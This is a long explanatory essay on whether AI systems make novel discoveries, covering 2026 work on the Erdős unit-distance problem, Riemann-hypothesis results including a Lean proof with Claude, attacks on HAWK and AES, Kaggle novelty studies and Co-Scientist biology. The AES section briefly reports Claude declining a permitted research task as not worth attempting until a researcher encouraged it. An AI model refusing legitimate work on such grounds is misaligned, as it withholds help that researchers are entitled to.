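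Anthropic's published proof, *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, refutes Erdős's exact bound, but its exponent still falls towards 1 as n grows, and Litt called the result "a bit worse". A one-page argument by L. Alpöge gets a comparable result from more elementary number theory, and *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* is a complete Lean version of that argument. By then everyone involved knew that the conjecture was false, so these results are weaker evidence than OpenAI's original result, but they make Wood's opinion more plausible. Tao, too, can easily imagine people or machines finding the simpler construction first and refining it into OpenAI's.

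Still, whether people would have found the counterexample has little bearing on the broad claim, which is about what machines can do. Mathematicians often make discoveries that a colleague would have made a few years later, and their work still counts as new. The question matters more for judging AI's progress. If the missing step was small, the model's advantage may have been persistence and broad knowledge more than deep insight.

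Gowers first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture, and spent an evening thinking that it might soon be all over for mathematicians. It was "a big relief" to learn that it was a disproof, because a proof would have seemed to need a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation, and he wrote that no previous AI proof had come close to that standard.

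The experts disagreed about whether AI would soon be able to build theories. François Charton, who works on AI for mathematics at the company Axiom, told Physics World that building theories was "completely out of reach right now" and would probably depend on people for some time. Gowers guessed that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories and formulating definitions. He also expected it would soon solve many problems that mathematicians would find hard to dismiss in hindsight as easier than they had looked.

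## The Riemann hypothesis

*The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a survey from February, calls the hypothesis "perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics". It concerns the prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Unlike the more neglected Erdős problems, it had occupied number theorists for more than 160 years. AI systems produced two important partial results, in August and October 2026. On 20 November, exactly six months after OpenAI announced the unit distance disproof, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic.

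### From prime numbers to zeros

Primes become rarer among larger numbers. There are 25 below 100, but near a million only about one number in 14 is prime. A simple formula estimates how many primes lie below any limit, and its error is small:

| Limit | Primes below the limit | Error of the estimate | Square root of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78,498 | about 130 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 50,847,534 | about 1,700 | 31,623 |
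| 1 trillion | 37,607,912,018 | about 38,000 | 1,000,000 |

The Riemann hypothesis amounts to the claim that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit. In symbols, if π(x) is the number of primes up to x and Li(x) is the estimate, then for some fixed C and all x from 2 upwards

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x log x

Coin tosses produce similar errors. In a million tosses, the number of heads typically differs from half a million by about 500. The hypothesis therefore implies that the number of primes stays about as close to its expected value as the result of a random process would.

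The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann put it differently in 1859. He studied the zeta function, which for numbers s above 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

For s = 2 the total is about 1.645. Euler had already shown that a product with one factor for each prime gives the same value, which is why the function carries information about primes. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, and asked where it equals zero. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All the other zeros lie in a vertical strip where a, the real part, is between 0 and 1. Riemann thought it very probable that they all lie on the strip's center line, now called the critical line, where a = 1/2.

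Each zero in the strip adds a wave to the error in the prime count. The wave from a zero with real part β grows like x^β, so if every zero has real part 1/2, every wave grows like √x. A single zero with a larger real part would eventually cause much larger errors.

### Why mathematicians expected to need new mathematics

Mathematicians had already proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. One example counts the pairs of whole numbers x and y from 0 to 6 for which y² and x³ + 1 leave the same remainder when divided by 7. One would expect about 7 such pairs, and there are 11. If 7 is replaced by any prime p above 3, and x and y run from 0 to p − 1, the count differs from p by at most 2√p, which is about 5.3 when p is 7. The square root plays the same role here as in the prime count, and the general theorem is called the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields.

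André Weil proved the analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields around 1940, but he had to rebuild the foundations of algebraic geometry, the study of shapes that equations describe. It was reasonable to expect Riemann's original question to require work on at least that scale. In *An essay on the Riemann Hypothesis*, Connes hoped that the problem would long remain a reason to "explore new parts of the mathematical world". One of his strategies was to adapt Weil's proof to the original question using noncommutative geometry, a subject he had largely founded.

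The neuroscientist Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Tao took a similar view in March 2026, saying that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. The second possibility turned out to be important.

### August: from 41.6% to 67.2%

Since nobody could prove that all the zeros lie on the critical line, mathematicians tried to prove it for as large a share of them as possible. Norman Levinson proved it for a third in 1974, and Brian Conrey for two fifths in 1989. Others then raised the figure to 41.6%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude raised it to 67.2%.

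Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* points out that even 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because 100% of an infinite set can still leave exceptions. For example, only 1,000 of the first million whole numbers are squares, and the share falls towards zero as the range grows. In this sense 100% of whole numbers are non-squares, although there are infinitely many squares.

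Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two copies developed the key ideas and 13 gave them suggestions. Another 30 looked for new ideas without success, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. Claude also downloaded 54 papers to make sure nobody had found the result before.

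The proof starts from a space of functions and a rule, due to Weil, that assigns a number to each function. Zeros on the critical line account for directions in the space where the number is positive, and zeros off the line account for directions where it is negative. The aim is to show that the number must be positive in many directions. Claude used an inequality that needs only two totals, roughly a sum and a sum of squares. For example, if some numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least five of the numbers must be positive, because with only four positive numbers the squares would add up to at least 25.

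Most of the material was already in the literature. Hugh Montgomery had introduced the relevant techniques in 1973 on the assumption that the hypothesis was true, and four mathematicians had recently shown how to manage without that assumption. Claude combined their work with a paper by Enrico Bombieri from 2000. According to Anthropic, Claude's own step was to treat the whole space at once, with the positive and negative directions together. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford who does not work for Anthropic, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". Although his wording was tentative and the result drew on existing work, his judgement counts against the revised claim that AI systems solve open problems only where existing techniques suffice.

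The case that no person supplied the decisive idea is stronger for this result than for most. According to Anthropic, Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". The paper, which lists Claude as its author, also credits him with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Even so, Sumner is not a mathematician and is unlikely to have thought of the inequality.

Claude also switched from the question it was given to one it could answer. Andrew Sutherland of MIT took this as further evidence that AI can do interesting research, "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". The switch is relevant to Roitblat's argument that people structure every problem for the machine, but Claude did not have to invent its new question, because mathematicians had been trying to raise the same percentage for decades.

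### October: the quasi-Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced 377 results in mathematics. One of them was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states that for some number θ below 1, no zero of the zeta function has a real part greater than θ. The Riemann hypothesis is the case θ = 1/2.

Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region along the strip's right edge, and this region became ever narrower higher up. They could not rule out zeros arbitrarily close to the edge. The new theorem shows that all the zeros are at least a fixed distance from the edge.

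For the prime count, it means that the error grows no faster than about x^θ. If θ were 0.9, to pick an illustrative value, the error for a limit of 10^100 would be at most about 10^90, compared with about 10^50 under the full hypothesis. The first bound is far weaker, but previously nobody had proved a saving of any fixed power of x.

Claude's August result showed that more than two thirds of the zeros are on the critical line but left open where the others are. OpenAI's theorem limits where every zero can be, without showing that any more of them are on the line.

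In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called the implications "staggering", because most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow in some form from the weaker version. Lichtman, who had praised the proof of Erdős Problem 1196, called the quasi-Riemann proof the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far "by quite a margin".

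Experts had long expected that even this weaker theorem would require new concepts, but the proof connected old concepts without introducing any new ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof relies partly on techniques that Dunn and Radziwiłł pioneered, and both were among the number theorists who worked through it.

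His description supports the revised claim about existing techniques, whether or not one counts such a synthesis as novel. It also shows that the claim is hard to apply in advance. If the people who developed the techniques did not know they were enough to solve the problem, a sceptic could not have predicted that a machine could solve it.

### November: the proof

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement. Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised in the late 1960s for counting solutions like those of y² = x³ + 1. Stepanov's method was much more elementary than Weil's, and in outline it has three steps:

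1. Construct a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, and make each solution a repeated zero. For example, (x − 3)² has a repeated zero at 3, because the factor x − 3 occurs twice.
2. Use the rule that a polynomial has at most as many zeros as its degree, counting repeats.
3. Divide. If the degree is 100 and every solution counts ten times, there are at most ten solutions.

The polynomial's repeated roots make the bound tight, and one checks for them by differentiating the polynomial. Whole numbers have no direct counterpart to differentiation, so it was unclear how the method could work for ordinary primes.

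Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts instead. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another with different symmetries. Lifts can be applied in a chain, with each lift imitating one repeat. For a sum over the powers of primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

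The method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for the larger family of Dirichlet L-functions. These govern how primes are distributed among the possible remainders when divided by a given number, for instance how many primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

Alpöge published the proof only in Lean. He also produced an English version of more than 250,000 pages, but thought it unreadable. The Lean version has about 17 million lines. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

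### How the Lean community checked it

Normally, experts would have needed months to referee a proof of this importance. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day and expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. The volunteers had to establish four things:

- **The statement is right.** A computer can confirm a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. Here the statement was already in Lean's Mathlib library, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit their argument.
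- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same file.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of Alpöge's library with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- **Every step is valid.** Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs of their own that they cannot accept a false argument, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

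Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. It covered all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The proof is correct, and no solution can have leaked to the model. It is less clear than it was for the unit distance disproof whether a person supplied the decisive idea, because Alpöge, an expert, took part throughout.

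He had planned since he was a student to work on the problem one day, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. By his account, he was pursuing a combination of two ideas that already worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a situation that resembled that setting. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him. The later stages depend on automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, a branch of number theory in which he says he has little mastery. He warned that he was partly paraphrasing Claude's summaries of those stages and might have to correct his description.

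The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. It started with a determinant in Stepanov's style, which Mowshowitz attributes to OpenAI's announcement the same day, so one company's AI results seem to have helped with another's.

Claude appears to have done most of the work of turning Alpöge's strategy into a proof, including the step that impressed him most. A sceptic can fairly say that Alpöge chose the problem and the strategy, but the strategy was an analogy, and many people had found analogies for the Riemann hypothesis without being able to turn them into proofs. The account of exactly who did what rests on Alpöge's word, since no outsider watched them, and he works for the company that sells Claude. But if he had wanted the credit for himself, he would have had reason to say that he did most of the work.

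The division also matters for the $1 million prize that the Clay Mathematics Institute offered in 2000 for a proof. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the prize rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

### The predictions that failed

When the August result came out, Scientific American wrote that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before. Maynard said that, even on a very optimistic view, there was "no pathway for any of these approaches to deal with the actual Riemann hypothesis". Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof either.

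Maynard was talking about particular approaches, and he may still be right about them, because the November proof took a different route. He gave no hint in the remark that another route would succeed within about 100 days.

According to Zador, Tao said on a podcast in October that AI still could not tackle the Riemann hypothesis and that it would take something beyond current AI. Tao thought people and AI systems together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge announced the proof five weeks after the podcast. In Tao's defence, Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude, which the public could not try in October. Tao's earlier remark that the problem needed either new mathematics or a new connection has held up better.

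Forecasters with no reputation in number theory to protect were also wrong, so professional caution about a famous problem can't explain all of this. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the projected date was in the 2040s as late as July and 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz notes that many participants do not keep their forecasts up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026. When someone asked Claude about a 40-day window, it put the probability at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

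None of these forecasts depended on the broad claim, since anyone who predicts a solution with AI in 2035 or 2050 already believes that machines can contribute to one. The forecasters were wrong about how soon it would happen. The evidence counts more strongly against the broad claim, which gives no reason to expect such a solution at any date.

Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis for decades as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, well before anyone knew whether it would be easy for a machine. After earlier successes, one could reasonably suspect that AI systems were solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for them. His point addresses the complaint that testers select their examples afterwards, but not the problems that AI systems have failed to solve. *Math 2.0*, a set of slides from October by Tao (2026), noted that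 most problems at the frontier remained unsolved even after massive spending on computation.

### Zador's map of five proofs

Mathematicians had often remarked that proofs found with AI draw on more areas of mathematics than human proofs. Zador tried to measure this by comparing five proofs written in Lean. Two involved AI: Alpöge's proof and OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The three human proofs were Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Lennart Carleson's 1966 theorem on Fourier series, and the proof by Gowers, Tao and two colleagues of a conjecture in combinatorics.

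Zador had Claude help him with the analysis, which went as follows:

1. Sort about 30,000 highly cited mathematics papers by title and topic into 35 fields.
2. Assign each Lean file to one of the fields, going by the file's name and the names of the results in it.
3. Measure how many fields a proof's steps cover. A field with few steps adds less to this figure, so a proof with nine tenths of its steps in one field and the rest in another counts as covering fewer than two.
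4. Measure how often a step in one field uses a step from another.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ranked first on both measures. It covers 12 fields, and 29% of its links connect different fields. This would be expected if the model's advantage comes from training on a wide range of texts, which was also Litt's explanation for the unit distance disproof.

Zador, who warns that he is not a mathematician, says he made the map for fun, and there are good reasons not to rely on it. It covers only five proofs, which differ in subject as well as in who found them. Carleson's theorem, for example, would presumably fall mostly under analysis whoever had proved it. Zador also sorted the files for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes more roughly than the others. Automatic sorting is unreliable in any case. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a separate map of Alpöge's files made with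 a different method, reports that its field labels match a language model's reading of the same files only about half the time.

The library's length is also a problem, because its 17 million lines may include steps that the argument doesn't need. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, soon rewrote the proof in about 300,000 lines. Anthropic later cut it to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the short version still covers 12 fields, the finding will be much more convincing.

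Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. The comparison is only partly apt. If each step of a proof offered 100 choices, a 20-step proof would have 10^40 possible versions, too many to search without guidance. Larson doubted that machines could guide a search for explanations, but in August Claude found an idea that worked after only several hundred failures.

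### A proof that nobody has read

No person has read all 17 million lines. McBurnett reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, said soon after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that what Alpöge released is therefore not a proof in the full sense.

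For most of history, they write, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true, and other mathematicians could then learn those ideas and build on them. Readers could also, in principle, follow the proof themselves, so they did not have to take anyone's word that the theorem was true. A formal proof that people cannot follow establishes that the theorem is true, but it does not give them ideas to build on or let them check the reasoning themselves.

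The point about trust is the weaker half of the objection. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can rerun the checks, as Rubinstein did, and different people wrote the programs. Readers still have to trust software, but trusting a readable argument is also risky. McBurnett describes a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page manuscript that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. When about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, they found 293 statements that were false as printed and one essential step that was equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

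The point about understanding is stronger, and Alpöge largely shares it. He said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and that he intended to understand it and explain it to others. Several people have started this work. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but its second version still reduced the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proved none of them outright. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear Jack Thorne discuss the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

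The objection does not apply to the other two results. Number theorists worked through the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis within about two weeks, and Anthropic's mathematicians condensed the August argument into a short note for experts. Machines can evidently produce proofs that people understand, although people do not yet understand this one.

The objection also does not rescue the broad claim, which is about solving problems, not explaining the solutions. In an earlier essay, *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) themselves asked what would become of mathematics if AI could now answer questions at its frontier. One can agree with everything they say about the purpose of proofs and still accept that the question Riemann left open in 1859 has an answer, and that a machine did much of the work of finding it.

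Their objection is stronger for new concepts. Zador says mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof, whereas Alpöge calls some of its ideas new. To settle this, specialists will have to trace the main steps to earlier work, as they did within days for unit distances. Some early evidence suggests that others can use the method. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended it to families of number fields, although its result depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet checked in Lean.

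## Cryptanalysis, laboratory science and engineering

A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, and a program can mark a contest solution in seconds. Developers use quick checks like these as the reward in reinforcement learning, and an AI system working on a problem can use them to discard bad ideas. A biologist who wants to know whether a drug slows a disease has no such quick check, and has to grow cells, treat them and wait.

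Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that AI agents have made ideas easy to generate, while testing them remains slow and costly. If AI systems succeed in mathematics mainly because checks are quick, they should do worse where checks are slow or give little information.

### HAWK and AES

A digital signature lets a computer confirm that a message or website is authentic. HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers, was under consideration for a US standard. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced a much faster attack on it. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000.

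Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles an attacker's work. They had expected that breaking a small version of HAWK would take about 2⁶⁴ steps. Claude's attack needs about 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. In general, the attack roughly halves the scheme's strength in bits, though larger versions remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the lost strength but reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. According to The Hacker News (2026), the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement.

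The model apparently supplied the key idea. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on things like how to keep track of ideas. Two copies of the model developed the attack together. One had rejected the key idea as infeasible before the other found a way to use it.

The attack is less impressive as an example of novelty. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) notes that it extends well-known tools and uses no fundamentally new mathematics. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Daan van Gent, who had worked on attacking HAWK himself, believes in hindsight that only one modest step was missing. Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks came very close, and that finding the right direction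 is harder than taking the final step. A person reached similar results later the same week. If that person already knew an attack existed, that was a useful hint, as it was for the unit distance problem.

The attack on HAWK therefore fits the revised claim that AI systems solve open problems only where existing techniques suffice. It is weak evidence against the broad claim, because breaking a new scheme by extending known tools is close to solving a new instance of a known problem. But specialists who knew those tools had looked for an attack and stopped one step short of finding it.

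Claude's second result was about AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in ten or more rounds, and cryptographers study weakened versions with fewer. Claude sped up the best existing attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. At first it declined to work on the problem, on the grounds that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher. It had presumably picked up this pessimism from the literature. The researcher encouraged it and reminded it to look for something worth publishing, and about three days later Claude had the main idea for the faster attack.

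The HAWK attack is much easier to check than the AES attack. One can test it by picking a random key and seeing whether the program recovers the key. The AES attack requires 2¹⁰⁵ encryptions, which would take over a million years at a billion billion per second. Claude could test parts of its idea by computer, but nobody can run the whole attack. Much of the work therefore fell to people. Claude found the attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right, partly because they were not cryptographers.

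### Novel entries in machine-learning competitions

Some engineering problems have no correct answer, but their solutions can be scored automatically. On the website Kaggle, for example, contestants build programs that make predictions from data, such as which disease appears in a photograph of a cassava leaf. The site scores each program, but the score does not show how much better another approach might do.

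Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, tested AI agents on ten past Kaggle competitions. The agents used GPT-5 or the openly available Qwen3-32B, and each run allowed up to ten complete attempts in eight hours. To measure novelty, the researchers compared each attempt with between 877 and 3,747 public human solutions to the same competition:

1. A language model summarises the human and AI solutions, so that differences in coding style matter less.
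2. A program finds the human solutions most similar to the agent's.
3. GPT-5 compares the agent's approach with those and rates its novelty from 0 to 4.

| Solutions | Average novelty |
|---|---|
| Human bronze medallists | 0.29 |
| Human silver medallists | 0.52 |
| Human gold medallists | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B, in two harnesses | 0.80 and 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 1.42 |
| AI solutions written for a different competition | 2.39 |

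GPT-5's solutions were almost twice as novel as those of the gold medallists, but only 17 of its 80 runs scored well enough for a medal. Among people, more novel solutions tended to be more successful.

A high novelty score means little by itself, since the highest-scoring entries, in the last row of the table, were solutions to the wrong problem. GPT-5 scored well below them, which suggests that its unusual approaches at least suited the task.

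Bhushan and colleagues attributed the poor results largely to agents sticking with unusual approaches that scored poorly. They examined 92 attempts that were among the most novel but had some of the lowest scores. In 87% of these cases the agent went on to refine the approach, and the typical gain was zero. In one run on the cassava photographs, GPT-5 reached the maximum novelty rating by its fourth attempt and then got the same accuracy six times in a row, with no signal that the approach had reached its limit.

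The comparison is somewhat unfair to the medallists. They produced their solutions after the competitions had ended, when they could see what had worked, so they had good reason to stay close to known methods. The ratings are also uncertain, because GPT-5's judgements were checked only on how much an attempt differed from the agent's own earlier attempts, not from human solutions. On that check, they agreed fairly well with the judgements of three human annotators.

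Ten attempts is also very few, given that Claude tried 650 failed ideas before its August result on the Riemann hypothesis. Both models in the competition study date from 2025. The study is good evidence that those agents did more than copy human solutions, and that an automatic score was not enough to make their new ideas useful.

### Co-Scientist and the stolen tails

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents, built on Gemini, that propose and criticise hypotheses and rank them in a tournament. Its best-known test involved stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They travel in shells like those of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage uses its tail to attach to bacteria, usually of only one species or strain. Yet biologists had found identical cf-PICIs in many species.

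José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how cf-PICIs get into different hosts. The cf-PICIs build their own shells, without tails. The shells leave the cell and pick up tails from various phages, and each kind of tail gives access to a different host.

Before publishing this, the team asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs could spread between species. Within two days it returned five ranked hypotheses. The top-ranked one was that the shells interact with the tails of many different phages. Google DeepMind reports that Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had looked at his computer, and learned that it had not. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) concluded that AI can act as "a creative engine".

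Critics soon noticed that much of the answer was already in print. The team's *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (2023) had shown that cf-PICIs make their own shells and steal only tails from phages. Co-Scientist had this paper. A New Scientist article reposted by Fanatical Futurist (2025) concluded that the system had received everything it needed and had not produced an entirely new idea. Penadés himself said, "Everything was already published, but in different bits."

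At the time of the 2023 paper, the researchers thought that a cf-PICI could use only the tails of a phage infecting the same cell. The puzzle is solved if cf-PICIs can also take tails from outside the cell, a possibility missing from the paper. This answer can be partly inferred from the question, because if tails determine the host and cf-PICIs steal only tails, the explanation for the wide spread of cf-PICIs probably involves tails.

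The people who knew the subject best did not take this step at once, though it looks small in hindsight. Copernicus had to set aside what astronomers believed, whereas Co-Scientist may never have picked up the assumption. Having the facts was not enough to find the answer. Penadés said that the other AI systems his team tried did not find it, and that some failed even when given the paper describing it.

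The popular comparison between two days and a decade is misleading because Co-Scientist produced a list of guesses in two days, while the team's years included the experiments that showed which guess was right. A good guess at the start could have saved the team much of that time, but they would still have had to test it, and perhaps the other four as well.

### Hypotheses that people then tested

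In the cf-PICI case, the answer existed before the AI system made its guess. In other projects, the hypothesis came before the experiment, as is usual.

In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked the AI system Co-Scientist for existing drugs that nobody had yet tried against acute myeloid leukaemia. Experts chose three of its suggestions to test on cells. Two had little effect. The third, KIRA6, halved the viability of one leukaemia cell line at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while non-cancerous cells needed 180 nanomolar for the same effect, so a suitable dose might kill the cancer and spare healthy tissue. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, more than the non-cancerous cells did.

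The prediction about KIRA6 was confirmed only to a limited extent, as the drug worked in a dish on some of the cells. The idea was not completely new, because researchers had already explored the protein KIRA6 blocks as a target in this leukaemia. Co-Scientist itself rated the hypothesis moderately novel.

*Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison between Co-Scientist and a human expert. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for drugs against liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Co-Scientist suggested three types of target, and Peltz picked two others that had more support in the literature. In small lab-grown models of the liver, drugs against two of Co-Scientist's targets reduced the scarring, but drugs against Peltz's did not.

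That result is striking but small. If exactly two of the five targets were bound to work and chance alone decided which, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. Peltz also found two earlier studies, among more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, that had tested one of the successful drugs, vorinostat. The idea of using it was therefore not new, though finding a neglected idea in a literature of that size is valuable.

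Robin, an AI system from the research organisation FutureHouse, proposed treating macular degeneration, an eye disease, with a Japanese glaucoma drug. Clinical Laboratory International reports that in follow-up tests the drug made certain retinal cells clear away debris 1.89 times as fast. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* describes a team of AI agents that designed 92 nanobodies, small proteins that work like antibodies. Two of the nanobodies bound to the spike protein of recent coronavirus variants.

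Whether two out of 92 is a good result depends on how often other methods succeed. *When AI Does Science* (2025) shows one way to make this comparison. An AI system called Kosmos had proposed 12 genes whose activity would predict the return of prostate cancer, and the researchers compared them with thousands of random sets of 12 genes. They found both promise and pitfalls across several hypotheses of this kind.

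Expert opinion of a proposal is much weaker evidence than an experiment. When specialists ranked proposals from Co-Scientist and three other AI models on 11 research problems, Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from ranking the four at random.

Experiments can also guide an AI system while it works, as a checker does in mathematics. In an OpenAI project, GPT-5 proposed changes to a procedure for copying DNA, scientists tested them, and the model used the results to suggest more. After several rounds, the procedure yielded 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. The most notable change added two proteins that work together, one to untangle loose ends of DNA and the other to guide each strand to its match. OpenAI calls the mechanism novel. The slow feedback from experiments evidently did not prevent progress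 here, although it helped that the scientists could count the correct copies.

Most of these successes are fairly clearly new instances of known types of problem. Matching old drugs to new diseases, for example, is a well-known kind of search. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, or 78,200 possible pairs. The results show that AI hypotheses can hold up in laboratory tests, but they are weaker evidence that a machine can solve a new type of scientific problem.

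### Measurements without an experiment

The strongest recent statement of the opposite view is the Novelty Horizon paper by Kimuya and colleagues, which holds that the horizon is inherent in systems that predict one word at a time. Its background discussion names GPT-5.2, Claude and Llama as examples.

The experiment used a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. The researchers compared three sets of readings:

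- **Without guidance:** a model received only basic facts about the circuit and wrote a program to generate the readings.
- **With guidance:** the same model also received the full experimental procedure, including the circuit diagram, the types of diode and sensor, and the instruction to average 10,000 samples.
- **Real:** the researchers built the circuit and measured it.

Kimuya and colleagues reasoned that if the model lacked only information, the full procedure should have brought its data much closer to the real readings, but it did not. The guided readings all fell below 0.3 volts, where the diodes have little effect, and contained far too many extreme values. The model also failed in a separate test, where it wrote out numbers directly instead of writing a program. They concluded that better prompts cannot overcome the limit.

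A simpler explanation for the readings' suspicious neatness is that a program calculated one quantity from the others. If a program sets the voltage at 0.6 volts and the resistance at 2 ohms, it calculates a current of exactly 0.3 amps, and the three numbers always agree. Real instruments measure voltage and current separately, each with its own error, so the numbers never agree perfectly. The mismatch in the generated data was about the size of a computer's rounding errors, as one would expect from such a calculation. A person could also write this kind of crude simulation.

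A physicist without the apparatus would also have to make up the readings. The solution to a problem, by contrast, follows from information the solver has or can obtain. Scientists sent GPT-5 the results of its DNA experiments, so it did not have to invent them.

The wrong voltage range is a fairer criticism. An electronics engineer with the same list of components would probably have predicted it better, since textbooks explain how diodes limit a voltage. But that makes the error look more like a mistake about something familiar than a failure on something new. The main comparison also covers only one circuit and one model, which is too little to establish a limit for every language model.

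The paper is more convincing as a warning against using generated numbers as evidence. Medical researchers already create artificial patient data that match the statistics of real data, and Kimuya and colleagues are right that such a match does not show that the data reflect the underlying causes. To test whether models predict experimental results less accurately than people, one could give engineers the same description, have them predict the readings before anyone switched on the circuit, and compare their errors with the model's.

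## The narrower claim: new instances of familiar categories

Someone who accepts the results on contests, games and open problems can still hold the narrower claim that AI systems can solve new problems, but only as new instances of familiar categories or by recombining known ideas. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, published in August 2026 on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, states this claim well. It sorts AI's mathematical results into two kinds. Some are counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove. Others apply known techniques to problems where the human experts either didn't know the techniques or hadn't thought of using them.

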